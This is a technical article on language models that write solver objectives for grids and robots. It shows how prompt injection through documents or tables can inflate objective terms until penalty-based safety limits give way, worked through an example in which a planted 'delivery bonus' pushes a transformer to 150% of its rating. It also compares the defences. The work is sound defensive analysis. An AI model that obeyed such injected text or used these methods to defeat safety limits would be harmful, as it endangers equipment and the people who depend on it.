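# Hard constraints and penalty terms when language models write optimisation objectives

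## How does text become a solver's objective, and where can a safety limit be written?

An optimisation model describes a decision in mathematics so that software called a solver can search for the best choice. Grid operators use such models to decide which power stations run each hour, factories use them to plan production, and some robots solve a small one several times a second to work out their next movement. Solvers are mature products, and the harder part is writing the model, which has usually taken a specialist. *OptiMUS-0.3* (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 81% of the users of Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, held advanced degrees. Large language models can now do much of this work, turning a description in ordinary language into a model that a solver can run.

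That convenience creates a security problem. Anyone whose text reaches the language model may influence what the solver optimises, and the solver does not check the objective against what the operator meant. The damage depends heavily on where the designers wrote their safety limits, the requirements that must hold even when breaking them would improve the objective value. A limit can be written inside the objective as a penalty term, where it competes with the other terms, or outside the objective.

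### The parts of an optimisation model

AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues use the example of a factory that makes several products from limited raw materials, machine time and labour. The variables are the quantities the solver can set, here the amount of each product. The data are fixed numbers, such as prices, the labour each unit needs and the total labour available. The objective is the quantity the solver maximises or minimises, here revenue. The constraints are conditions on the variables, for instance that production uses no more labour than the factory has. The solutions that satisfy every constraint form the feasible set, which the solver searches for the solution with the best objective value.

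*SemOPT* (2026), a paper on repairing the modelling errors of language models, gives the general form:

minimise f(x), subject to g(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) = 0

Here x stands for the variables, f for the objective, and g and h for the constraints. Maximising revenue is the same as minimising its negative. The data appear in f, g and h, so one number in a spreadsheet may be a price in the objective and the next a capacity in a constraint.

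The objective ranks solutions, and a gain in one of its terms can make up for a loss in another. A hard constraint defines the feasible set by excluding solutions that break it. The solver may not return a solution that violates the constraint by more than a small numerical tolerance.

### From a request to a schedule

*From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization* (Hu, Zhao and Yue, 2025) describes a system for unit commitment, which means deciding which generators to switch on in each hour and how hard to run them. In the sample request, the operator of New England's grid asks to meet demand over 24 hours at the lowest production cost, and provides a list of generators and a demand profile. Generator G001 costs $13.54 per megawatt-hour and, once on, must stay on for at least 48 hours. Demand in the first hour is 20,198 MW.

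The language model (GPT-4 in the tests) first converts this text into a structured record with fields such as costs, capacities and demand. Ordinary code then checks the record for missing fields, wrong types and simple contradictions, such as a generator whose minimum output exceeds its maximum. Next, the language model combines the record with a standard unit-commitment template, writes a short mathematical specification, and turns that into Python code for Gurobi. The 13.54 is now a coefficient in the objective, and the 20,198 is part of a constraint. Gurobi solves the problem and returns a schedule with its total cost, which the software checks against the request before reporting to the operator. If the code fails or no solution exists, the software sends the error back to the language model for up to five rounds of repair, which carries its own risks when the failing part is a safety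 limit.

The extracted objective is the part of the objective that the language model wrote from text, which in this system is practically all of it. The checks are good at catching malformed input, but they would miss a cost of 3.54 where the true figure is 13.54, because the wrong figure has the right type and contradicts nothing.

### How an attacker's text arrives

Prompt injection is an attack in which untrusted input manipulates a language model's output. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to a lack of separation between inputs. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one sequence of text, whereas a conventional program can receive its instructions and data through separate interfaces. Separators in the text mark the boundaries between these inputs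 but do not enforce them.

They distinguish three routes of injection. In direct injection, the attacker types the request. In indirect injection, the hostile text is in something the language model reads while working, such as a file or a search result. In supply-chain injection, the attacker plants it in a retrieval database or in training data. Indirect injection is the obvious worry for an optimisation pipeline, because the person making the request is usually an employee who doesn't want to damage the plant. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) lists equipment descriptions, vendor documents, tickets, alarm notes and retrieved records as possible carriers in a grid control room.

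Tables belong on that list too. A false price in a supplier's spreadsheet can enter the objective without any hidden instruction, because the pipeline is designed to copy such numbers across. An injected term is any term or coefficient that enters the extracted objective through text an attacker wrote.

Rafy's assumptions about the attacker suit this question well. The attacker controls some of the natural-language text that the language model reads and knows the required output format, but cannot operate the equipment directly. The network model, the configured limits and the state estimate remain trustworthy. Rafy assumes that an injection can produce any output in the permitted format, rather than trying to predict which phrasings will fool the language model. In optimisation, this means assuming that the attacker can make the language model write anything the pipeline allows. That is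 pessimistic about any single attempt, but the safety argument no longer depends on how often injections succeed.

A stronger attacker could also forge the measurements. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a study of agents for electricity distribution grids, points out that the earlier work it reviews never corrupts the evidence that both an agent and its safety gate rely on. Changing how a limit is encoded would not help much against this attack, because a false power-flow reading can satisfy the constraint while the real flow exceeds the limit.

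### How much the language model writes

Under that assumption, the attacker can affect whatever the designers left to the language model. Existing systems differ greatly in what they leave to it, but most use one of three arrangements.

In the broadest arrangement, the language model writes the whole program. OptiMUS-0.3, one of the systems from which this line of work grew, extracts the data and a plain-language statement of each constraint and of the objective, rewrites each statement as mathematics, generates Python for each, and assembles the code into one file for Gurobi. A language model even decides what counts as a constraint. In one exchange that AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues reproduce, which involved no attacker, a weaker model (Llama-3-70B) suggests that a cap on the fraction of prices that may change is more of a guideline, and gives a confidence of 2 out of 5 that the cap belongs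 in the program as a constraint. A stronger model, GPT-4o, overrules it.

Newer systems of this type can handle messier input. In *ORPilot* (Xie, 2026), the language model first questions the user until the problem is clear. The user then supplies tables as data files, and the model writes a script to compute any values the tables lack, such as distances from coordinates or the large "big-M" constants that some constraints need in order to switch on and off. Another call generates the solver code, which runs in a sandbox and is sent back for revision if it fails. On IndustryOR, a benchmark of industrial problems, ORPilot reached 75% accuracy with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with a reported 37% for OptiMUS-0.3 with GPT-4o. These systems also no longer need to be elaborate. *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two light set-ups,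 each with a single model role, on 2,634 problems, using models of at most 27 billion parameters. Both outperformed six more complicated agent workflows running on the same models.

When a language model writes the whole optimisation model, hostile text can change any part of it. The text can add a term to the objective, delete a constraint, loosen a constraint's right-hand side or turn the constraint into a penalty term, which language models sometimes do unprompted. A hard constraint therefore protects little if the language model writes it. ORPilot has a partial remedy, though Xie built it for reproducibility. It can save a finished optimisation model in a structured format, which ordinary code translates for any of five solvers without calling a language model again. Text that arrives after the save cannot change the optimisation model's structure, although altered data files can still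 change its numbers.

A narrower variant starts from a standard model and edits it. *ProOPF* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents 12,000 examples that pair plain-language requests with changes to a standard model of power flow through a grid. Some requests only adjust parameters, while others extend the model's structure. If a pipeline accepts structural extensions, hostile text can again be used to change the constraints.

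The second arrangement comes from robotics. In model predictive control, a controller plans a short stretch ahead by solving an optimisation model, carries out the first action, and then solves again with fresh measurements. In *NARRATE*, Ismail, Arbues and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write the objective and constraints of such a controller for a robot arm. Told to move on top of a blue cube without hitting a red and a green one, GPT-4 wrote an objective that measures the squared distance to a point above the blue cube, and two constraints that keep the gripper at least half a cube's width from the others. The engineers added their own constraints, which hold the gripper above the table and limit its speed. The solver treats both sets as hard constraints, but hostile text could remove only the ones GPT-4 wrote, such as the clearance around the red cube.

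*Hey Robot!* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2024) describes a navigation system in which a language model writes the code of the objective and rates the importance of each term from 0 to 10. The constraints against collisions with people and walls stay in code that the model does not write. An attacker acting through the language model could therefore change the objective freely but could not change those constraints.

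In the third arrangement, the program is fixed and the language model only sets numbers in it, mostly weights. *DEMONSTRATE*, by Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues (2025), rebuilt the NARRATE design this way. The objective is a weighted sum of cost features, and the system learns those features and the constraints beforehand from demonstrations. At run time, it converts the description of a sub-task into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and a learned function maps the embedding to the weights. A similarity check is meant to stop sub-tasks that are too different from the demonstrated ones. A language model still draws up the list of sub-tasks, so text can change which ones run but cannot add a new kind of term to the objective.

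In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026), a language model chooses six weights for a car's objective as whole numbers from 1 to 10. The software divides each weight by the average of the six and multiplies it by a nominal value set by an expert. An attacker could therefore raise a weight to at most four times its nominal value, by getting it set to 10 and the other five to 1, for an average of 2.5. The weight on ordinary collision risk, one of the six, could fall to about 12% of its nominal value if it were set to 1 and the others to 10. The prompt printed in the paper also permits 0, which would remove the collision-risk term. A passenger must approve a plain-language summary of each change before it takes effect, but the language model also writes that summary.

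The two navigation systems handle the collision limit differently. In *Hey Robot!* it is a constraint. In the later driving system it is a very large fixed penalty that applies once the probability of collision passes a threshold. The language model cannot edit the limit in either system, but in the driving system the penalty is added to terms whose weights the model controls.

A language model restricted to supplying numbers can sometimes still change the constraints. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, lists constraints and triggering thresholds among the parameters that a language model may supply. In *Language-Guided Terrain-Adaptive Neural MPC for Autonomous Traversal of Articulated Tracked Robots*, Gan, Chen and colleagues (2026) let a language model propose new weights and speed bounds for a search-and-rescue robot. A gate clips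 each proposal to a preset range and limits how fast a value may change. The preset range is therefore the real limit on speed, because the bound inside the solver can move anywhere within it. An accepted change stays in force until new guidance arrives, so the effect of one hostile message can persist until then.

### One transformer, four ways to write its limit

We can compare the encodings with a small example, a transformer rated at 100 MW that can physically carry 150 MW. Each megawatt carried for one hour earns 40, and x is the power carried.

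The gap between rating and physical capacity is realistic. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Power Transformers, Part 7* (2009), which reproduces a loading guide of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), allows transformers of up to 100 MVA to carry 1.5 times their rated current in a normal daily cycle, as long as temperatures stay within bounds. For a load that draws no reactive power, MVA and MW are the same number. The newer edition, IEC (2018), still gives recommendations for loading above the rating. Such loading adds risk and wear. With its hottest spot at 140 °C, ordinary paper insulation ages 128 times as fast as at its reference temperature of 98 °C. Overloading may therefore show no immediate effect, and the operator can't rely on physics to enforce the limit. Suppose the operator has chosen x ≤ 100 as a safety limit.

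Without that limit, the model is to maximise 40x with x between 0 and 150. The limit can enter in four ways:

- Penalty term: maximise 40x − w · max(0, x − 100), subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 150.
- Hard constraint: maximise 40x, subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 150 and x ≤ 100.
- Lexicographic priority: over 0 ≤ x ≤ 150, first minimise max(0, x − 100); then, among the solutions that achieve this minimum, maximise 40x.
- Action filter: let the planner choose the x between 0 and 150 that maximises 40x, then send the smaller of x and 100 to the equipment.

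In the penalty term, max(0, x − 100) is the number of megawatts above the limit, and w, the penalty weight, is the penalty for each of those megawatts. A lexicographic priority ranks objectives so that a lower one is optimised only among the best solutions for the higher ones. An action filter runs after the planner and blocks or replaces actions outside an allowed set; this one replaces them.

In all four versions, engineers write the limit and the range from 0 to 150, and the language model has no access to either. The model extracts the objective, 40x, from a price table and a few documents. An attacker who can write in one of those documents can change the 40 or add another term to the objective.

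## Why can an added or inflated objective term outweigh a penalty?

In the penalty version of the transformer model, the solver's task is to

maximise c·x − w·max(0, x − 100), subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 150

Here c is the coefficient the language model extracts, which is 40 if nobody has tampered with the documents. Suppose the engineers set the penalty weight w to 500, more than twelve times the price. Each megawatt adds 40 to the objective, but the penalty subtracts 500 for each megawatt above 100. The solver therefore returns exactly 100 MW, with an objective value of 4,000. At 150 MW the value would be 6,000 − 25,000 = −19,000.

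Suppose an attacker inserts a sentence about a delivery bonus of 600 per megawatt into a vendor document, and the language model adds 600x to the objective. The coefficient c becomes 640. Each megawatt above the limit still incurs a penalty of 500 but now adds 640, so the solver raises x to the physical maximum of 150 MW, one and a half times the transformer's rating. The objective value there is 96,000 − 25,000 = 71,000, compared with 64,000 at 100 MW.

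The run looks normal because the engineers' penalty term is still in the code, w is still 500, and the solver correctly reports an optimal solution. The bonus affects the schedule even though nobody has to pay it. The extra 50 MW earns 2,000 at the true price, but the schedule depends only on the number in the objective.

The solution also switches abruptly, from 100 MW for any positive c below 500 to 150 MW for any c above 500. At exactly 500, every value from 100 to 150 MW is equally good, and the solver may return any of them. An operator who tests the penalty with prices up to 400 would see no drift and could easily conclude that the limit is secure.

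### How large does the weight have to be?

The penalty holds while w is larger than the limit's Lagrange multiplier, which is how much the best objective value would improve per unit if the limit were relaxed. Raising the transformer's limit from 100 to 101 MW would add c to the best value, so its multiplier is c.

The same comparison works for a broad class of problems. A penalty is exact if it reproduces the constrained solution at a finite weight. *Sufficiency of Exact Penalty Minimization* (Mangasarian, 1983) covers convex problems, such as linear programs, in which every local optimum is also a global one. Suppose such a problem has a solution, and some point satisfies all the constraints, with room to spare in any that are not linear. If the penalty is w times the sum of all the violations, and w exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier, the penalty and constrained versions have exactly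 the same solutions.

The proof is short. Write the problem as minimising f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, with multipliers uᵢ and a constrained solution x*. For any other point x,

f(x*) ≤ f(x) + Σ uᵢ·gᵢ(x) ≤ f(x) + Σ uᵢ·max(0, gᵢ(x)) ≤ f(x) + (largest uᵢ)·Σ max(0, gᵢ(x))

The first inequality is the defining property of multipliers in a convex problem, that no point does better than x* when each limit is weighted by its multiplier. The second holds because multipliers are never negative, so removing the reduction for unused room can only raise the total. The third replaces every multiplier with the largest. The last expression is the penalty version with w set to that multiplier. With any larger w, a point that breaks a limit has a strictly worse total than x*. If w equals the largest multiplier, there may be ties, as there were at c = 500.

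Some designers penalise only the largest violation instead of the sum. The weight w must then exceed the sum of the multipliers. Suppose three limits have multipliers of 40, 25 and 10. Breaking all of them by one unit improves the objective by about 75 but adds a penalty of only w, so w must be more than 75. A penalty on the sum would be 3w for the same move. Breaking the first limit alone would then give the largest gain per unit of total violation, about 40, so any w above 40 is enough. *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming* (Han and Mangasarian, 1979) gives a general result that covers both rules. Total violation can be measured in any norm, and the threshold is the size of the multiplier vector in the corresponding dual norm.

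The transformer model keeps the range from 0 to 150 as an ordinary constraint and penalises only the limit at 100. In *Exact Penalty Methods with Constrained Subproblems*, Janesch and Santos showed that a penalty remains exact when only some constraints are penalised, at least near the solution, and that the threshold for the penalty weight depends only on the multipliers of those constraints.

In model predictive control, the multipliers change with every new measurement. Kerrigan and Maciejowski extended exact penalties to this setting in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (2000). The weight must be large enough for every state from which the constrained model has a solution, as Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini recount in *Dealing with infeasibility in multi-parametric programming* (2023). Kerrigan and Maciejowski proposed finding such a weight by going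 through all combinations of active constraints, which they judged computationally intensive.

Zeilinger, Jones and Morari state in *Robust stability properties of soft constrained MPC* that if the penalty weights are at least as large as the Lagrange multipliers at every state considered, the softened controller takes the same action as the hard-constrained one wherever the limits can be met. Since computing the multipliers for every state may be impractical for a large system, they suggest a more conservative upper bound. These calculations assume that engineers have chosen the cost function. If a language model writes part of it, the bound has to cover every objective the model might write as well as every state.

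### Why no fixed weight is safe against an unbounded objective

Multiplying the whole objective by a positive number k, while leaving the penalty and the constraints unchanged, makes every objective value k times as large. The gain from relaxing any limit also becomes k times as large, so all the multipliers do too. The constrained solution stays the same, because scaling the objective does not change which solution is best.

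The penalty version does change, because maximising k·f − w·v, where v is the total violation, gives the same answer as maximising f − (w/k)·v. An attacker who can't change w can therefore weaken the penalty by inflating f. In a convex problem with unique multipliers, as in the example, the constrained solution stops being optimal as soon as w/k falls below the largest multiplier of the original problem. Slightly exceeding the limit with that multiplier then gains more per unit than the penalty takes away. For the transformer, this happens once k exceeds 500/40 = 12.5.

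This argument applies only when the objective already pushes against the limit. If the limit isn't binding, its multiplier is zero, and multiplying it by k leaves it at zero. For example, if the transformer's owner lost money on every megawatt, the best load would be 0 MW, and inflating the loss would change nothing. But the attacker could still add a new term that rewards load. For any penalty weight the engineers choose, some coefficient on that term would outweigh it, as long as the pipeline accepts coefficients of any size and the equipment can physically exceed the limit.

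Honest mistakes can have the same effect. If a supplier lists prices in cents instead of euros, 40 becomes 4,000, and a penalty weight of w = 500 is no longer large enough to enforce the constraint. The engineers chose 500 by comparing it with prices in euros, but the model contains no record of that comparison.

### Squaring the violation

Many designers square the violation, partly because the resulting curve has no corner, which suits solvers that follow slopes. The transformer model becomes

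maximise c·x − (ρ/2)·max(0, x − 100)², subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 150

where ρ is the penalty weight. At x megawatts, with x above 100, a little more load adds c per megawatt and costs ρ·(x − 100). The two balance when the excess over the limit is c/ρ. With ρ = 500 and c = 40, the solver returns 100.08 MW, which is a violation of 0.08 MW with no attacker involved. With c = 640 the excess grows to 1.28 MW.

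A small violation always improves the penalised objective, because at the limit the squared penalty has a slope of zero while the original objective is still rising. Han and Mangasarian's conditions exclude this penalty because they require a penalty to rise at a positive rate as soon as there is any violation. A larger ρ reduces the error without removing it. Izmailov and Solodov (2022) show that, for a given objective and under fairly mild conditions, the distance between the penalised and the constrained solution is at worst inversely proportional to the weight. The formula c/ρ follows the same pattern.

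In this example, though, the squared penalty handles an injected term better than the linear one does. The marginal penalty rises with the violation, so a moderate bonus yields a moderate excess instead of a jump to 150 MW. Designers can also combine the two forms. Han and Mangasarian note that a violation plus its square gives an exact penalty, and Zeilinger and colleagues' controller uses a norm term for exactness and a quadratic term for easier tuning. In the transformer model, the combined penalty leaves no excess when c is at most 500. Above that, the excess is (c − 500)/500, up to the physical maximum. The table shows the load in megawatts that the solver would return.

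| Coefficient c | Linear, w = 500 | Quadratic, ρ = 500 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 100.08 | 100 |
| 640 | 150 | 101.28 | 100.28 |
| 4,000 | 150 | 108 | 107 |
| 25,500 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

This comparison is a bit unfair to the linear penalty. The weight w is a cost per megawatt and ρ is a cost per megawatt squared, so setting both to 500 does not make the penalties equally strong. At an excess of 50 MW, the quadratic penalty is 625,000 and the linear one is 25,000. Still, the last row shows that a large enough objective term can outweigh the quadratic and combined penalties too.

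Another way to deal with the built-in violation is to start the quadratic penalty early, at 99 MW. With ρ = 500, the load then stays at or below 100 MW until c exceeds 500, the same threshold as before. The operator loses almost a megawatt of capacity at normal prices.

Designers sometimes knowingly give up exactness for speed. In *Fast Model Predictive Control with Soft Constraints*, Richards replaced the corner of the linear penalty with a smooth approximation, so the controller needed no extra variables to measure violations. In simulation, a run of just under 4 seconds performed about as well as a 12-second run of the conventional method. Richards states that the approximation loses the guarantee that violations occur only when they are unavoidable.

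### Objectives that are not convex problems

An attacker can add a term that makes the problem non-convex, and then a penalty weight above the multiplier may not enforce the limit. Suppose the injected term is 2x², so that the objective without the penalty is 40x + 2x². Its slope at 100 MW is 40 + 4·100 = 440, so the multiplier is 440. This is below w = 500, and the penalised objective does fall just past the limit. But the slope of 2x² keeps growing while the linear penalty's slope stays at 500, so the penalised objective falls until 115 MW and then rises. It is 24,000 at 100 MW and 26,000 at 150 MW, so a solver that finds the global optimum returns 150 MW.

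Han and Mangasarian's result for non-convex problems applies here. Under suitable conditions, a weight above the multiplier threshold makes the constrained solution a local optimum of the penalty version, better than the points around it. The result does not cover points further away. A solver that searches only locally may also stop at a point that breaks the constraint, however large the weight. Janesch and Santos illustrate this with the equation x(x² − 1) + 1 = 0. A penalty on the error in this equation has a local minimum where the equation does not hold. Raising the weight does not remove that minimum, because the weight multiplies the whole error.

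Some penalty schemes fail even without an attacker. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, criticise a practice that is common in deep learning, which is to add the constraint function itself to the objective with a fixed weight. They give a one-variable example:

minimise cos(x), subject to sin(x) ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2

The cosine falls as x grows, so the solution is the largest permitted x. When ε = 0.5, this is arcsin(0.5) = π/6, or about 0.52. The objective value there is about 0.87 and the multiplier is about 0.58.

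The scheme they criticise would instead minimise cos(x) + w·sin(x). For any w ≥ 0 this curve is concave (it bulges upwards between its ends), so its lowest point is at one end of the range. Its value is 1 at x = 0 and w at x = π/2. If w is less than 1, the answer is π/2, where sin(x) is 1 and exceeds the limit by the most. If w is more than 1, the answer is 0, which satisfies the limit but raises the objective from 0.87 to 1. If w is 1, the two ends tie. No weight gives π/6, and setting w to the multiplier 0.58 gives the worst violation.

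The scheme no longer includes the threshold ε. Subtracting it, to give w·(sin(x) − ε), would only add a constant to the objective. If the engineers likewise penalised the transformer's whole load x instead of the excess max(0, x − 100), the objective would be 40x − 500x and the solver would switch the transformer off. With the injected bonus, the objective would be 640x − 500x and the solver would choose 150 MW. At best, with no bonus and w exactly 40, every load from 0 to 150 MW would tie.

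A penalty that applies only to violations behaves differently, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism. In their example, the objective would be cos(x) + w·max(0, sin(x) − 0.5). Up to π/6 the penalty is zero, and the best point is π/6. From there to π/2 the curve is again concave, so the minimum is at one of the two ends, where the values are 0.87 at π/6 and 0.5w at π/2. The penalty version therefore returns π/6 for every w above √3 (about 1.73). A finite weight is enough, but it has to be more than three times the multiplier. The scaling argument also applies here. The limit holds with w = 2, but multiplying the cosine by 1.2 raises the required weight to about 2.08 and moves the answer to π/2.

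Ramirez and colleagues also tried the weighted-sum scheme on a small classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tested 20 weights, up to 100. The 14 smallest gave at most about 54%, and the other six gave 75% or more. Of those six, the one closest to the target had an accuracy of 74%, while a method that adjusts the weight during training met the target with an accuracy of 84%. They acknowledge that a finer search might find a suitable fixed weight. More broadly, they argue that penalties weaken accountability, because lowering a weight relaxes the requirement but can pass for ordinary tuning, whereas changing a stated threshold is a visible decision. Injection makes the relaxation even harder to notice, because the weight in the code doesn't change.

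### When a penalty does hold

Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold, where a hard limit would be more precise than the problem justifies. A penalty can also protect a safety limit, provided the engineers can bound how much a violation could improve the extracted objective.

The bound is easiest to derive when the solver chooses among separate options. Suppose the extracted objective always lies between a lowest value L and a highest value U, whatever the language model writes. Let δ be the smallest violation that any option breaking the limit can have, and suppose at least one option respects the limit. An option that breaks the limit then has a total of at most U − w·δ, and one that respects it has a total of at least L. Every option that respects the limit beats every option that breaks it if

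w > (U − L)/δ

Suppose the transformer's load comes in blocks of 10 MW and c must lie between 0 and 100. The objective then ranges from 0 to 15,000, and the smallest possible violation is 10 MW, so any weight above 1,500 is enough. The argument doesn't require a convex problem. It would also hold with the term 2x², as long as U included it.

A fixed penalty F for any violation, however small, only has to exceed U − L. The driving system's collision penalty is of this kind, and its software already caps the adjustable weights. If its designers also had a bound on the terms those weights multiply, they could calculate whether the penalty is large enough.

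*An Exact Penalty Method for Mixed-Integer Programs* gives a more general result for models that mix whole-number and continuous variables. If the data are rational numbers, a norm penalty on the equality constraints is exact, and a counterexample in the paper shows that no differentiable penalty can be exact for all such models. This result also applies to one given objective, so a pipeline would still need a weight that works for every objective the language model could produce.

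With purely continuous variables, a violation can be arbitrarily small, so the smallest δ is effectively zero and the formula gives no finite weight. For convex problems, Mangasarian instead gives a bound based on any point that satisfies all the penalised limits with room to spare. The sum of the multipliers is at most the gap between the best constrained value and the value at that point, divided by the smallest amount of spare room. Because this bounds the sum, it works for a penalty on the summed violations and for one on the largest violation.

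In the transformer model, the point x = 0 is 100 MW below the limit. If ordinary code caps c at 100 before the model reaches the solver, the best constrained value is at most 100·100 = 10,000. The multiplier is then at most 10,000/100 = 100, so w = 500 is safe by a factor of five. The injected 640 becomes 100, each megawatt above the limit adds at most 100 and incurs a penalty of 500, and the solver returns 100 MW. Any cap below 500 would protect the limit. The same reasoning applies to the version with 10 MW blocks, so the figure of 1,500 was much larger than necessary because it took into account only the objective's range and not its shape.

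A cap has to apply to the combined effect of everything the language model wrote. If the code checks each term separately, six injected terms of 100x would each pass and together make 600x. The term 2x² was enough to overload the transformer, although its coefficient is only 2. A coefficient on another variable can also affect the load indirectly. If a constraint sets some variable y equal to 10x, a reward of 100 per unit of y amounts to 1,000 per megawatt. Bounding is much easier when engineers have fixed the form of the objective and the language model only supplies numbers. When the model writes the whole objective as code, the checker has to work out how large a reward that code could produce.

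Ordinary code can remove the scale. Before the real run, it can solve the model twice without the penalty to find the highest and lowest values of the extracted objective, then divide the objective by the difference. The range is then 1 whatever the attacker wrote, so multiplying by k has no effect. For discrete options, any w above 1/δ is enough. For a convex problem, w must exceed 1 divided by the spare room at a known safe point, which is 0.01 for the transformer. This method requires two extra solves, each of which must find a true global bound, and it gives no guarantee for objectives such as 40x + 2x² with continuous variables, where the problem isn't convex and δ is zero.

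Electricity markets have long used objective coefficients that outsiders supply, in the form of bids. The California Independent System Operator, which runs a large wholesale market, caps energy bids. Its market software also has "penalty prices" at which it relaxes constraints, including the requirement that supply equal demand, when necessary to reach a solution. When a federal order led the operator to raise its bid cap from $1,000 to $2,000 per megawatt-hour, it scaled the penalty prices to match (CAISO, 2021). If the penalty price for unmet demand had stayed at, say, $1,200, the software would have left demand unmet rather than accept a genuine bid of $1,500.

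The case also shows why a cap can't be set very low. Prices do spike, and a cap of 100 would make the transformer's model undervalue power in the hours when it is most valuable. CAISO addressed this with a second threshold, and says its revised rules require suppliers in its area that bid above $1,000 to base their bids on verifiable actual or expected costs. A pipeline could likewise give extracted prices a hard ceiling that w is known to outweigh, and a lower threshold above which a price needs confirmation from a source the attacker can't edit.

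## Does raising the penalty weight solve the problem?

Instead of capping what text can add to the objective, designers can make the penalty heavier. They can set one huge weight at the start, multiply the weight until the violation disappears, or adjust a multiplier during the run. Any of these would stop the injected bonus of 600 in the transformer example, so the important test is whether each still works when the attacker writes a larger number.

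### One huge weight at the start

A big-M penalty is a penalty weight so large that the designers expect violating the constraint never to improve the objective. The weight is often a guess, such as 1,000,000. With that weight, the transformer stays at 100 MW until the coefficient c exceeds 1,000,000, and an attacker can exceed it by adding a few zeros to c.

Designers can also calculate the weight. Alessandroni, Ramos-Calderer and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating the quantum Big-M problem*, give two formulas for minimising an objective f whose variables are all 0 or 1. The constraints are equations with whole-number coefficients, so any violation, once squared, is at least 1. Here δ is any positive margin:

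- M = the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients in f, plus δ
- M = (the value of f at some known feasible solution) − (a lower bound on f) + δ

The second formula uses the earlier argument about separate options, but with the value of one known feasible solution in place of the worst value any option could have. Any solution that breaks a constraint is then worse than the feasible one the designers already have.

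Suppose the transformer's load again comes in blocks of 10 MW, with c = 640. Written as a minimisation, the objective is −64,000 at 100 MW and −96,000 at 150 MW. A penalty for one block of overload is safe if it exceeds the difference of 32,000. That is 3,200 per megawatt, five times what the example needs.

Both formulas calculate the penalty weight M from the coefficients in the objective. If ordinary code applies them after the language model has finished, M grows with any large coefficients the attacker wrote, and an exact solver with unlimited precision will return a solution within the limit. That protection disappears if the engineers calculate M once from normal prices, or if the language model supplies M itself.

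### Multiplying the weight until the violation disappears

Awai, Itoh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the solution performance of the augmented Lagrangian function on Ising machines*, describe the usual loop:

1. Start with a small weight and solve the penalty version.
2. If the answer satisfies the limit, stop.
3. Otherwise multiply the weight by a fixed factor greater than 1 and solve again.
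4. Give up after a preset number of rounds.

With c = 640 and a factor of 10, the first round uses w = 500 and returns 150 MW. The check finds an excess of 50 MW, so the second round uses w = 5,000. Each megawatt above the limit then adds 640 to the objective but incurs a penalty of 5,000, so the solver returns 100 MW and the loop stops. If the attacker had written 640,000, the loop would have needed five rounds, ending at w = 5,000,000, and each further zero in the coefficient would add another round.

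Suppose the software allows only four rounds. The last weight is then 500,000, which is less than 640,000, and the last answer is still 150 MW. Sending that answer to the equipment would overload the transformer. The software can prevent the overload, even though the weight is too small, by refusing to send any answer that breaks the limit.

So the acceptance test enforces the limit. If the designers replaced the rule for raising the weight with random numbers, a loop that accepts only loads of at most 100 MW would still never release an overload, though it would find an acceptable answer less often. The test has to compare x with 100 directly, in code the language model can't change. Checking the solver's status would not help, because the solver correctly reports 150 MW as optimal for the weight it received.

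Published loops end in different ways. *1-bit RIS-aided Index Modulation with Quantum Annealing*, a 2025 paper on radio transmission, returns the best feasible solution found in any round, so it never returns one that violates a constraint. *DiffOG* (2025), which adjusts robot trajectories, runs its loop for a fixed number of iterations or until the largest violation is below a tolerance. If the loop stops because it has run out of iterations, the violation may still be above that tolerance.

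*Scalable Synthesis of Minimum-Information Linear-Gaussian Control by Distributed Optimization* (2020) describes a path planner that multiplies the penalty weight up to a maximum. The procedure may still converge to a path that breaks the original constraints, in which case the planner restarts from a different path. If the first path is feasible, the planner can instead replace the penalty with a hard constraint by fixing all the violation variables at zero, which keeps every later path feasible.

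With a squared penalty, raising the penalty weight ρ shrinks the violation but never removes it, because the excess is c/ρ. If c = 640 and the loop starts at ρ = 500 and multiplies ρ by 10 each round, the excess first falls below a millionth of a megawatt in the eighth round, when ρ is 5 billion.

### Updating a multiplier during the run

An augmented Lagrangian method avoids such weights by adding a second adjustable number, u, which estimates the limit's Lagrange multiplier. For the transformer, each round solves

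maximise c·x − (1/(2ρ))·max(0, u + ρ·(x − 100))², subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 150

and then updates the estimate:

new u = max(0, u + ρ·(x − 100))

*The Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (Deng, Wang et al., 2025) gives this update for inequality constraints in general. If u starts at 0, the first round uses the ordinary squared penalty, and the solver returns 101.28 MW for c = 640 and ρ = 500, as before. The update then sets u to 500 × 1.28 = 640. In the second round, the marginal penalty at 100 MW is already 640, so the solver returns exactly 100 MW with ρ still at 500.

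In the practical version in Deng and colleagues' survey, if the violation is within the current tolerance, the algorithm updates u and tightens the tolerance for the next round. Otherwise it keeps u unchanged and multiplies ρ. It stops only when the violation is within the final tolerance and it has solved the last round's problem accurately enough. The acceptance test is therefore part of the stopping rule, but if a programmer adds a time limit, the algorithm can stop without passing the test.

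A larger injected coefficient slows the method down. The excess cannot be more than 50 MW, so with ρ fixed at 500, each update raises u by at most 25,000. A coefficient of 10 million would therefore take at least 400 updates. Raising ρ speeds this up but reintroduces the large weights the method was meant to avoid.

Some software also limits the multiplier. *Complexity and performance of an Augmented Lagrangian algorithm* (2019) reports that the program Algencan discards multiplier estimates that become very large. In the transformer model, the excess is (c − u)/ρ up to the physical maximum, so if the multiplier u stays below c, reducing the excess further requires a larger ρ.

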